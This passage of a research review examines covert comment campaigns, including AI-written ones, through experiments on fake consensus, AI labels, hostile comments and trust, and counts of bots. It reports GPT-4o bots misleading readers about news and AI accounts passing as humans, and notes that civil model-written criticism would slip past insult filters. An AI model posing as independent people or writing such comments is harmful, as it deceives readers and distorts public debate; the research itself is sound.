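Most exposed operations reached few real people. The *Science* article cites a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited such campaigns, and that AI removes much of the cost. But cheaper writing doesn't by itself attract an audience. High Five could produce comments in bulk, and most got no response.

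Low engagement is weak evidence that the comments affected nobody. Most people who read comments never react to them, and a reader who scrolls past 50 similar comments may conclude that the public agrees with them without clicking "like" on any of them. None of the investigators asked readers what they thought, so the best evidence of how such comments affect readers comes from experiments with forged comments.

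The operations that OpenAI caught may also have been less effective than the ones it missed, if careful operators are better at both hiding and persuading. But a campaign that reached millions of people would give journalists, platforms and rival politicians many more chances to notice it. The lack of a large exposed success is therefore some evidence against very large hidden ones. It is little evidence about small campaigns in local threads, where a couple of hundred comments can be most of the discussion.

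## Experiments on comments that suggest a consensus

Experimenters study how forged comments affect readers by choosing or writing comments, randomly assigning people to different versions of a thread, and comparing their answers. These experiments suggest that a few one-sided comments can change what readers think other people believe. Readers' own opinions change less consistently, and almost none of the experiments measured trust in institutions.

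### How readers get from comments to public opinion

Researchers usually describe the effect of these comments in two steps. A reader first takes the comments as a rough sample of what people think. She then adjusts her own view, or decides whether to voice it, based on what she believes everyone else thinks.

It is often sensible to give weight to an opinion that many commenters share. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Science by social media*, point out that a large group of independent people gives more reliable information than a small one. If ten strangers all complain that a new bus timetable is a mess, it probably is. This inference fails when one person or program wrote all ten complaints.

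According to the spiral of silence, a theory that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, and more of them fall silent. By contrast, the corrective action hypothesis predicts that people with strong opinions will speak up to correct what they see as a false picture of public opinion.

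*Staying silent and speaking out in online comment sections* (Duncan, Pelled and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 415 students at an American university. Each student read a news story about an invented state law that would require random drug tests for students on financial aid, followed by one of five sets of comments: supportive, opposed, mixed, uncertain or polarised. The comments influenced the students' opinions and what they wrote themselves. Students with strong opinions were more likely to comment when the existing comments opposed their views than when they supported them.

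A fake consensus may therefore provoke its most committed opponents into replying, but it is less clear whether it silences everyone else. Duncan and colleagues cite a 1997 meta-analysis that found no robust link between perceived public opinion and willingness to speak. The 2024 review *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes how bots could shift a debate without changing anyone's mind, by making people who disagree less confident about saying so. That result comes from computer models, not from observations of real debates.

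Perceived public opinion, the reader's own opinion, and trust are separate outcomes. Someone who reads a thread full of complaints about a new tax might conclude that most people oppose it, but still support it herself and trust parliament as much as before.

### Forged pro-Russian comments

Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl studied the first two outcomes in two papers on astroturfing, both about online disinformation that favours Russia. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, the researchers invented Facebook teasers for news stories from a reliable outlet and placed two user comments under each. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England, the use of toxic gas in Syria, and the manipulation of the 2016 American presidential election. The comments cast doubt on Russia's involvement or, in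 the Syrian case, the Syrian government's.

Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that just a few such comments could bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to the comments and found that the comments could also change readers' own opinions. The comments also left readers less certain of their opinions, which may be enough for a propagandist who wants to obscure who carried out a poisoning.

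The researchers also tried to protect some participants beforehand, a technique called inoculation. They compared three versions:

- a warning that someone was about to try to influence them;
- a rebuttal of arguments that the comments did not go on to use;
- a rebuttal of the exact arguments in the comments.

Only the exact rebuttal worked, and EU vs Disinfo reports that its effect had vanished after two weeks. A platform or government that wanted to use this method would have to know the argument in advance and keep repeating the rebuttal. Propagandists reuse arguments, which may make them easier to anticipate. EU vs Disinfo gives the example of "who benefits?", which pro-Kremlin outlets raise almost every time someone accuses Russian agents of a crime. Nobody has established how closely a rebuttal must match the comment.

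The exact rebuttal worked even though it didn't change how many people seemed to agree with the comments, which suggests that the comments influenced readers partly through their arguments. But the rebuttal also reduced the bias in how readers perceived public opinion. Readers who reject an argument may assume that others will reject it too.

The two papers cover the same topics and the same three kinds of inoculation, so they may well report on the same participants. Counting them as independent confirmation of each other would be unsafe.

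### A climate blog and its ten commenters

Lewandowsky and colleagues separated the effect of comments from the effect of the text above them. In 2014, a survey company recruited a representative sample of Americans for the study, and the researchers analysed answers from 393 of them. Each participant read one of two blog posts. One set out the evidence that people are warming the climate, and the other repeated common arguments against that conclusion. Below the post, ten comments under ten invented names either all accepted climate science or all rejected it. All were polite, so rudeness could not explain the results.

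| Blog post | Ten comments | Estimated share of readers who support the post | Own support for the post (1–5) | Own belief in human-caused warming (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts climate science | Agree with post | 64.7% | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Accepts climate science | Disagree with post | 48.1% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Rejects climate science | Agree with post | 63.5% | 3.46 | 2.99 |
| Rejects climate science | Disagree with post | 47.8% | 3.10 | 3.19 |

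Hostile comments lowered participants' estimates of support among other readers by about 16 percentage points, whichever post the comments appeared under. This is a large shift, but participants evidently didn't assume that the commenters were representative of all readers. When all ten commenters rejected a post, the average participant still thought nearly half its readers supported it.

The comments also changed participants' opinions of the post by a little under 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on belief in climate change was much weaker and, across all participants, not statistically significant, although the post clearly affected that belief.

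Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that comments still influenced belief indirectly, by changing how many other readers seemed to agree. Using a statistical model, they estimate that hostile comments under the scientific post would lower belief by 0.13 points. They suggest that on a blog with 1.5 million visitors, a shift that size could push many undecided people towards rejecting climate science.

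The 0.13 is a projection, however, and the measured difference under that post was 0.01. Under the contrarian post, the comments made a difference of 0.20 in the expected direction, but chance could account for the combined result. The model also depends on the assumption that perceived agreement affects belief. The researchers could randomly assign the comments but not participants' beliefs about other readers, so some of the link could run the other way, because people who accept climate science may assume that others do too.

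The comments did have a direct effect on belief in climate change among participants who read them carefully. Participants spent between 2.5 seconds and 75 minutes on the comments, and Lewandowsky and colleagues counted only the 183 who took between 100 seconds and half an hour as careful readers. But careful readers selected themselves after seeing the thread, so the groups being compared were no longer fully random.

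### Comments by language models under news stories

People may revise their opinion of a single news story more easily than a long-held belief about the climate. In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake after reading comments that supposedly came from earlier participants. A control group saw three comments, all written by people. A second group saw three human comments plus three by GPT-4o bots, which argued that real stories were fake and fake ones real. For a third group, the bots made the same arguments in replies to the human comments.

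Bot comments and bot replies both reduced participants' accuracy on individual stories by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also reduced each participant's ability to tell real stories from fake ones, by 0.61 standard deviations for bot comments and 0.73 for bot replies. Participants did worse mainly on stories that conflicted with their politics.

In this experiment, the bots also made people less willing to share real news, especially when the bots posted separate comments instead of replies. They did not make people more willing to share fake news.

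The design favoured the bots. Lu and colleagues chose stories that people found hard to judge (accuracy in a pilot study was mostly between 50% and 70%), so participants had good reason to look to others. The groups with bots also saw twice as many comments and replies as the control group. No group saw three extra misleading comments written by people, so the experiment can't show whether a language model misleads readers any better than a person would.

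Human-written comments can mislead readers. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom that produced more than 170,000 observations. When a comment wrongly disputed a true story, readers thought the story less accurate, even if the post displayed a news outlet's logo. Comments that correctly disputed false stories also made readers more sceptical of those stories. The experiments found signs that readers treat such comments as quick warnings and don't examine them closely. If so, an operator may only need a model that can write "this is fake" in many different ways, even if it can't argue well.

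The same influence can make people better informed. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation. They then saw three other people's ratings and explanations and could change their own. For some participants, a bot replaced one of the three people. It always gave the correct rating, with an explanation tailored to the participant, and it moved beliefs towards the truth. The bot had this effect without being in the majority, though its tailored explanation may have mattered more than its rating.

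### A study in which opinions barely moved

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, report a result that seems to conflict with the findings above. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom what they thought of universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three messages that people had written on r/changemyview, then gave their opinion again. Many didn't change their answer, and the overall distribution of opinion hardly moved.

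This is weaker evidence against the other experiments than it first appears. On each topic, participants read one of three randomly assigned sets of messages. One set had two messages in favour and one against, another had the reverse, and the third was more neutral. Even if every reader had moved towards the majority view, the shifts would largely have cancelled out in the total. None of the sets was designed to look unanimous. Participants knew only that the researchers had selected the messages, so they had little reason to treat three of them as a sample of public opinion.

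Opinion did change on one topic, universal basic income, where support fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, averaged over all three sets. Pressure to follow the majority can't easily explain this, because about as many people saw mostly favourable messages as mostly hostile ones. The messages against basic income may have been more convincing. Some people might also have become more doubtful when they thought about it a second time, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice without reading any messages.

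Pohl and colleagues designed the study mainly to test whether language models can stand in for human readers. They gave six models each participant's original opinion, personal details and the messages the participant had read, and had the models predict the participant's second answer. The models predicted changes of opinion more often than they occurred, but the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones. The models also could not predict which messages people would find convincing. Simulated audiences are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in research on how fake comments affect readers.

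### Whether knowing the source removes the effect

The best-known test of AI labels gives little support to the idea that telling readers a machine wrote the comments would weaken the effect of a fake consensus, although the test did not involve comments. Such a label should weaken the effect if readers are swayed because they take the commenters for real people.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The message had a label naming an AI model as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Reading it moved people's support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

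The labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than those without a label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Disbelief does not explain this result, because 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, according to the version published in 2026.

AI labels may have a larger effect in comment sections than in these experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, notes that the AI label credited an expert model trained in US policy, which might have impressed some readers. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and used messages that relied on evidence. A sound argument for paying athletes is still sound if a machine wrote it. But a comment such as "everyone I know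 is voting against this" is worthless as a sign of public opinion if the commenter doesn't exist, so an AI label would give readers a reason to ignore it. None of these experiments tested labels on a thread of comments from supposed citizens.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

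*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of consensus. In the experiment, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents that were openly identified as AI. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In a third, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it.

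On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them. Differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as policy preferences. People may accept that a machine has more accurate information than they do, but have less reason to be swayed by its position on a policy.

Some participants with these large changes moved towards the agents' views, while others became more set in their own, particularly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and seemed to be applying coordinated pressure. A clumsy fake consensus might therefore strengthen the view it is meant to weaken. Lee and Lee's experiment had no comparison group that talked to people, so it doesn't show how much the effect depended on the agents being AI.

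Disclosing a speaker's aims seems to reduce its persuasiveness more than disclosing that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in conversations between people and a persuasive chatbot. Telling participants that the chatbot was an AI did not make it less persuasive. Also telling them that it was trying to persuade them, and how, reduced persuasion by 6.83 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who read this fuller notice were more aware of the persuasion attempt, and they did not leave the conversation early.

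A general warning had done little against the pro-Russian comments, so it may matter that this notice described the particular speaker's aims and methods. People running a covert campaign would not supply such a notice, so a platform would have to identify the campaign and then tell readers both its purpose and which comments were artificial.

### How far the results apply to real threads and to trust

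People wrote many of the comments in these experiments, but the results are still relevant to AI-written comments. Comments create a false impression of agreement only if readers believe that separate people wrote them, and the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview showed that AI-written comments can pass for those of ordinary members.

A bigger problem is that researchers show every participant in an experiment the comments, whereas very few of the Facebook users whom Donati and Song reached opened the comments. Lewandowsky and colleagues' ten comments were also about a hundred words each, while those posted by the covert campaign in the Philippines were typically ten words or fewer. An effect measured under these conditions is likely to overstate the effect of one forged thread on the average platform user.

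Someone who sees the same view under every story for six months might be more affected than someone who sees two comments once, or might learn to ignore it. Single-session experiments can't show which happens. There is some evidence that conformity can last. Duncan and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people who faced a uniform set of opinions conformed in public, and did so again in private weeks later.

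Trust is where the evidence is thinnest. Lewandowsky and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Gallegos and colleagues and Pohl and colleagues did not measure trust in government, elections or the news media. A few results come close:

- In a 2012 experiment by Lee that Duncan and colleagues cite, people who saw comments opposing their own opinion rated a neutral news article as biased. They seemed to blame the news organisation for what its readers had written.
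- In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot that raised new arguments made people rate a discussion as slightly less representative. In the second of its two studies, this happened when the bot appeared as a moderator, with or without an AI label, and when it appeared as a participant labelled as AI. When it appeared as an ordinary participant, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.
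- In the climate experiment, people who read comments rejecting climate science gave somewhat lower estimates of how many scientists agree that people are causing global warming. A second statistical analysis did not confirm the difference.

The first of these is the most relevant to trust in the media, but it concerns only one article, and a reader can think an article is biased and still trust the newspaper. The second concerns trust in a discussion, and the third concerns what scientists think, not whether they are trustworthy.

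Researchers also cannot infer a change in trust from a change in opinion. If the pro-Russian comments convinced someone that Russia had not interfered in the 2016 American election, she might have more confidence in the result. But if they convinced her that Russia had not poisoned Skripal, she would have reason to trust the British government less, because it had blamed Russia for the attack.

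## Hostile comments and trust in institutions

Researchers often study different kinds of hostile comments under the single heading of incivility, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Some comments insult only the person they answer ("Learn to read, you moron"), some attack political opponents ("Anyone who votes for them is a traitor"), and some attack an institution ("This paper prints whatever the government tells it to"). A commenter can make that last kind of accusation quite politely. Readers also disagree about what is uncivil. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025) argues that people perceive the same conduct as uncivil in one situation and acceptable in another.

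Experiments show that comments attacking a news article can make it seem less credible. The evidence that hostile comments lower trust in government is much weaker, and hardly any of it concerns elections.

### Trust in the news media

The most direct evidence about the news media as a whole comes from Dobber and Hameleers's Dutch panel survey. People who read more comments at the second wave were more mistrustful of the news media at the third. Dobber and Hameleers draw on cultivation theory, which holds that repeated exposure to media gradually changes how people see the world. One thread about lying journalists might have no effect, but a year of such threads could lead readers to think that journalists normally lie. Newspapers that left commenting to social media did so partly to distance themselves from such comments, but Dobber and Hameleers conclude that this protects them less than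 they might hope.

The order of events in a panel survey is informative, but it doesn't establish the cause. Suppose a reader hears that a newspaper invented a source. She goes to the comments to see what others think, and a few months later she no longer trusts the press. The scandal caused both her comment reading and her mistrust. The result also concerns how much people read, so it can't show whether insults, accusations against journalists or something else in the threads lowered trust.

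Experimenters can rule out other causes of distrust, such as a scandal, by assigning comments at random. In *Comments and Credibility*, Naab, Heinbach and colleagues (2020) gave 226 German students an article that dismissed superfoods as a sales pitch. Most of the students also saw two polite comments below it, which either praised the article or called it one-sided and wrong. Students who saw the criticism rated the article's credibility at 3.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.64 both for those who saw praise and for those who saw no comments. Criticism lowered the rating about as much when the article was attributed to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected daily, as when it was attributed to the tabloid Bild. The comparison with no comments is slightly weaker because that version also didn't name a newspaper.

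The effect was less reliable in their second experiment, with 464 people recruited through Facebook groups. Participants read a post about vaccination from an invented news magazine. In most versions, a commenter accused the magazine of biased reporting and said that drug companies influence vaccine research. When this comment had no likes, it made no detectable difference to the article's credibility, which scored 4.62 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.69 without the comment. When the comment had 33 likes, the score fell to 4.06. The criticism evidently had little effect unless other people seemed to agree with it. An operator with 33 fake accounts could supply that many likes.

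Other users could repair the damage by defending the article, which then scored 4.67, compared with 4.34 when nobody replied to the critic. When the magazine's moderator defended it, the article scored 4.42, which was not significantly different from its score with no reply.

In July 2020, another group of German researchers tested how comments affected opinions of a whole newspaper rather than a single article. The newspaper was again invented, and about 1,100 people took part. Some saw a comment accusing the newspaper of hasty work, and others saw one accusing it of speaking for the government. The accusation of speaking for the government lowered the newspaper's perceived quality only among people who scored above about 3.9 on a five-point scale of cynicism about the media. It raised the newspaper's rating among people who scored below about 2.4, apparently because they came to its defence.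 The average participant scored 2.3, so the accusation probably helped the newspaper with more people than it hurt. The pattern was weaker five days later but still present.

Comments like these could lower trust in the media among cynics and raise it among supporters, leaving the average unchanged. However, the sample was well educated, and Germans had spent several years arguing over the far-right slogan "lying press", so readers elsewhere may be less ready to defend a newspaper they have never heard of. Unlike in the vaccination experiment, a reply from the newspaper helped. When it denied the mistake, its rating was 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale than when it said nothing.

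### Rude comments under news stories

Rudeness can affect readers even when a comment doesn't criticise the journalism, but experiments have found effects in both directions. Naab and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Prochazka, Weber and Schweiger in which uncivil comments made an article seem less ethical and harder to understand. In a 2010 experiment by Thorson, Vraga and Ekdale, a news story seemed more credible when the comments were rude and clashed with it ideologically, possibly because the story looked sober by comparison.

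A more recent pair of experiments measured trust itself. In the first, people who read uncivil comments trusted both the outlet and the media in general less than people who read civil ones. The civil comments may have caused some of that gap by raising trust, since the comparison was not with an empty comment section. In the second, researchers varied the target of the uncivil comments. Attacks on the story's author lowered trust in the media, and attacks on the outlet lowered trust in that outlet.

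*Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (2024) reports an experiment in which rude news comments made readers more anxious and angry, whether or not the comments also expressed disagreement. Angry readers are not necessarily distrustful, and the experiment did not measure whom they blamed. Its other outcome was participation.

### Trust in government, parliament and elections

In a meta-analysis of 35 studies, the average effect of political incivility on political trust was −0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.09). This effect is small, and there were some signs of publication bias, so null results may have gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for video than for other media and stronger in the United States than in Europe. The average effect of uncivil written comments in Europe could therefore be smaller.

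Bøggild and Jensen (2025) note in *When politicians behave badly* that survey experiments on political incivility give contrasting results depending on how researchers design them.

An Oxford master's thesis, *Manners cost nothing?* (2020), studied replies to tweets, a setting similar to a comment section. It analysed answers from 1,790 British Twitter users, who each took part in one of two experiments during the December 2019 general election campaign. Participants read a tweet by a fictional academic, who argued for leaving the European Union in one experiment and for more action against poverty in the other. Some then saw civil replies from the public, some saw abusive replies, and a control group saw none. All participants rated their trust in various groups on a five-point scale. The table shows how the replies changed the average ratings.

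| Trust in | Topic | Average without replies | Change with civil replies | Change with abusive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow Britons | Brexit | 2.37 | +0.20 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Fellow Britons | Poverty | 2.42 | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Politicians | Brexit | 1.90 | +0.14 (marginal) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Politicians | Poverty | 2.02 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |

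Participants seem to have held the abuse against other members of the public, the kind of people who wrote it. Their trust in politicians barely changed, though it was already so low that it had little room to fall. In the poverty experiment, even the control group had read an attack on the government, because the academic's tweet said ministers would have "blood on their hands". The estimate for that experiment is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, about −0.21 to +0.08 points, includes the average effect in the meta-analysis, which is roughly −0.17 points on this scale.

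The thesis excluded 92 people who misjudged whether the replies were civil, all from the groups that saw replies. The remaining members of those groups may have been more attentive than the control group, which weakens the comparison a little.

*Is context the key?* also found that uncivil political conflict in the news had no significant effect on cynicism in any of three European countries. It did make people less willing to take part in politics and less supportive of policies, especially those with little tolerance for disagreement.

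Civil discussion may affect trust in other people more than abuse does. *Civility and Trust in Social Media* (Antoci, Bonelli and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in a Facebook setting. According to a summary by IZA, the economics institute that published the paper, civil interaction significantly raised participants' trust, while uncivil interaction left it no different from the control group's. Similarly, in the British research, civil replies raised trust in fellow citizens in both experiments, while abusive replies clearly lowered it in only one.

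A likely explanation is that people already expect rudeness online, so they learn nothing new from another rude thread. If so, a politer forum might raise trust in other users, which would be relevant if AI text contributed to the small fall in hostility on r/politics after ChatGPT's release. It is unclear whether any of that trust would extend to parliament.

None of these three projects measured confidence in elections. *Manners cost nothing?* asked people whether they were likely to vote, and 94% to 96% said yes in every group, but a person can vote and still doubt the count. The projects also did not compare comments that attack the government with equally rude comments about something else. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for newspapers and found that the target of the comment mattered.

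### Social media use and trust in government

Large surveys have measured trust in government alongside social media use, which people sometimes treat as a proxy for exposure to comments. In *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) used 20 survey waves from May 2024 to February 2025, with 16,679 participants in the United States and 11,277 in Germany. They asked participants how often they got news from social networks and video platforms, and how much they trusted the government.

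The differences were small. Borukhson and colleagues converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1, so one step in the trust question, such as from "little trust" to "neither trust nor distrust", equals 0.25. Among Germans who used traditional media daily, the most frequent social media users scored about 0.05 lower on trust than the least frequent. Among Americans who used traditional media daily, the most frequent social media users scored about 0.05 higher. Among people who used little traditional media, the most frequent social media users scored 0.02 lower in the United States and 0.03 lower in Germany. Social media use explained at most 1% of the variation in trust within any of these groups.

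Even a large difference would not isolate the effect of comments. Someone who watches news clips on YouTube and never reads the comments can give the same survey answer as someone who reads 200 replies under every post. People who get news from social media may also differ in their politics from people who don't. Among the oldest Germans in the survey, AfD supporters got news from social media much more often than others did, and they reported almost no trust in the government. They presumably had political reasons to distrust it that were unrelated to online comments.

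The same problem affects research on trust in news. Fletcher, Andı and colleagues, in *The link between changing news use and trust*, analysed surveys of 667,001 people in 46 countries from 2015 to 2023. Trust in news fell more in countries where people moved away from television news and towards news on social media. Fletcher and colleagues suggest five features of social media that could explain this:

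- low-quality and false information;
- more contact with opposing views;
- an overwhelming number of sources;
- users who criticise and ridicule the news;
- publishers' pursuit of clicks.

Comments fall mainly under the fourth, though much of that criticism may appear in ordinary posts or come from politicians. The decline of television may also have lowered trust by itself, since people tend to find television news more credible.

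### Whether distrust comes first

People who already think the press lies have good reason to skip the article and go to the comments, where they can find others who agree. They may also notice hostile comments more than readers who trust the paper do. Either tendency would produce a correlation between seeing hostile comments and distrusting the press, even if the comments changed nobody's mind.

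To find out which comes first, Borukhson and colleagues used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It compares each person with her own usual level of trust and social media use, so a lifelong sceptic who has always used Facebook heavily does not create a false effect. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

trust now = usual trust + a × (earlier trust − usual trust) + b × (earlier use − usual use) + unexplained change

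use now = usual use + c × (earlier use − usual use) + d × (earlier trust − usual trust) + unexplained change

If b is negative, people tend to trust the government less than usual after a period of heavier social media use. If d is negative, they tend to use social media more than usual after a period of lower trust. The coefficients a and c measure how much an unusual level of trust or use carries over to the next survey.

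Borukhson and colleagues applied the full model, which also included traditional media use, to people who had answered three surveys four to six weeks apart. Among 1,649 Germans, heavier social media use predicted lower trust later, and lower trust predicted heavier social media use later. The second link was stronger, and they conclude that lower trust tends to come first. A 2025 preprint of *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust* had the order reversed. Since the published results show influence in both directions, the safest reading is that distrust and social media use reinforce each other, with distrust having the stronger effect. The links faded when the surveys were three months or more apart.

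The model showed almost no effect among the Americans. Borukhson and colleagues consider this result reasonably robust, but it comes from 419 people with an average age of 60. A sample of that size could easily miss a coefficient of 0.07, which they treat as a medium-sized effect in this kind of model.

The model controls for stable differences between people, but not for events that change trust and media use one after the other. A government crisis could lower someone's trust one month and increase their social media use the next. Borukhson and colleagues think a single event is unlikely to explain their results, because participants answered at different times and the association changed little throughout the survey.

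Distrust might affect what people notice. In a panel study of populist advertising, participants who reported seeing more populist adverts later had less trust in democracy, and those with less trust in democratic institutions later reported seeing more of the adverts. Platforms may have shown the less trusting participants more adverts, or those participants may have paid more attention to them. Surveys that ask people how many hostile comments they see can't separate these two explanations either.

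Commenters are also self-selected. Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, found that frequent commenters on Facebook were more likely to be interested in politics, and they attribute the toxicity of comments partly to who chooses to comment. If anger at an institution draws people into a thread, the hostility of their comments may be a result of lost trust as well as a possible cause.

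The Dutch result is compatible with a loop in which people may read more comments because they have begun to doubt the media, then doubt the media more because of what they read. The experiments on critical comments show that reading them can increase doubt, but in the experiment on the invented newspaper, they did so only among people who were already cynical.

### Hostility written by language models

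No published experiment seems to have randomly exposed people to AI-written hostility and then measured their trust in government, elections or the news media. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* comes closest. Participants used a mobile social media app in which GPT-4 wrote simulated users' posts, and the researchers varied how uncivil the political discussion was.

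Participants with the uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and commented less on political posts, but they wrote more posts of their own. Their writing contained more insults and profanity. They also came to view the other party's voters more negatively, while their opinion of their own side stayed the same.

People who are hostile towards political opponents could in principle become hostile towards institutions too. A comparison of election surveys covering 150 country-years found lower political trust where supporters of different parties disliked one another more. But distrust of institutions might equally make people more hostile to the other side. In addition, a change in party ratings in one experiment does not measure institutional trust.

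The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes a related experiment from the University of Copenhagen, with 3,303 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers had GPT-4 write political arguments in different tones, but they studied the quality of the discussion that followed.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, the results for human-written comments are a reasonable guide for readers who don't suspect that the commenter is fake. The comments that damaged the superfoods article were polite and gave reasons, which is how chatbots tend to write. An operator trying to discredit a newspaper could ask a model for civil, well-argued criticism, and a filter that looks for insults would let it through.

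## Perceived and measured numbers of bots

Many readers suspect that some commenters are fake. In one experiment, people guessed on average that 32% of social media accounts were bots, well above most estimates for Twitter as a whole. In individual Twitter discussions, however, researchers have classified anywhere from under 3% to nearly half of the accounts as bots. People therefore probably overestimate the share of bots among all accounts, but it is much less clear that they overestimate it in political threads.

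### How many bots people think there are

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked 964 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, what percentage of social media accounts were social bots. The participants then labelled 20 real Twitter profiles as human or bot, without being told which labels were right. Ten of the profiles looked like bots, and the other ten appeared to belong to real users. Afterwards, the participants estimated the percentage again.

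| Measure | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of accounts that are bots (average) | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Estimated share of accounts that are bots (median) | 30% | 35% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence of bots on oneself (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Perceived influence of bots on average users (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Share wanting "a lot more strict" rules on bots | 27.1% | 38.6% |

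Yan and colleagues suggest that the estimate rose by six points because participants generalised from the few profiles they saw. Half of these profiles looked like bots, so anyone who took them as a fair sample of social media had reason to raise a guess of 30%. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without seeing any profiles, so some of the rise could come from repeating the question. Repetition could not have affected the first estimate of 31.9%.

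Participants also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves, which psychologists call third-person perception. The gap was 1.1 points on a five-point scale before the task and slightly larger after it. The participants may have been partly right, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to be more familiar with the internet than the average person. However, their confidence before the task explained only about 1% of the variation in their performance, and their confidence afterward was not significantly related to it.

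Yan and colleagues asked the question about rules only in the second of their two experiments, which had 656 participants. People who became more worried about the influence of bots on others tended to want stricter rules afterwards, as did people who lost confidence in their own ability to spot bots. Changes in people's estimates of the number of bots did not predict changes in these preferences. The links were weak, with all the predictors together explaining less than 4% of the variation. Still, the results suggest that people may care less about how many bots exist than about whether bots influence other users.

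No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask what share of political comments people believe to be AI-written, or what share of commenters they believe to be bots. The detector company Pangram commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,557 people, published as *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026). The 67% is a share of people, not of content. Someone who noticed one fake video last year could count towards it, as could someone who thinks half of her feed is fake. Pangram also has a commercial interest in public concern about AI text.

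People can also suspect AI use where there is little of it. In the discussion experiment by Møller and colleagues, the control group suspected 14% of its members of using AI tools, which were banned. A few may have broken the ban, but probably fewer than 14%.

### How many bots researchers count

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, made one of the largest counts of bots. They combined about five billion tweets by some 200 million users from discussions of seven topics between 2018 and 2021, including elections, COVID-19 and two superhero films. A program called BotHunter scored each account from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be a bot, and Ng and Carley counted every account above 0.7 as one. The share of accounts counted as bots averaged 21.9% across the seven topics, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and reached 43% in the discussion of the 2020 American elections.

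Ng and Carley define a bot as any automated account, whatever its purpose. Their data include @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information under a name that identified it as a bot. Yan and colleagues, however, were interested in automated accounts that impersonate real users. Some of the accounts in Ng and Carley's 21.9% would therefore not be the kind of social bot that worries most people.

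Other counts from Twitter vary even more. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) and *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) summarise earlier results from several countries. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* and *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* examined individual discussions.

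| Discussion on Twitter | Accounts classified as bots | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's general election, 2017 | 2.6% (2,411 of 94,451) | *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* |
| A voting event | 13.4% | *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* |
| US presidential election, 2016 | About 14% (400,000 of 2.8 million) | *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* |
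| Leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, 2017 | 18% (18,324 of 99,378) | *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* |
| Seven topics, 2018 to 2021 | 21.9% on average | Ng and Carley |
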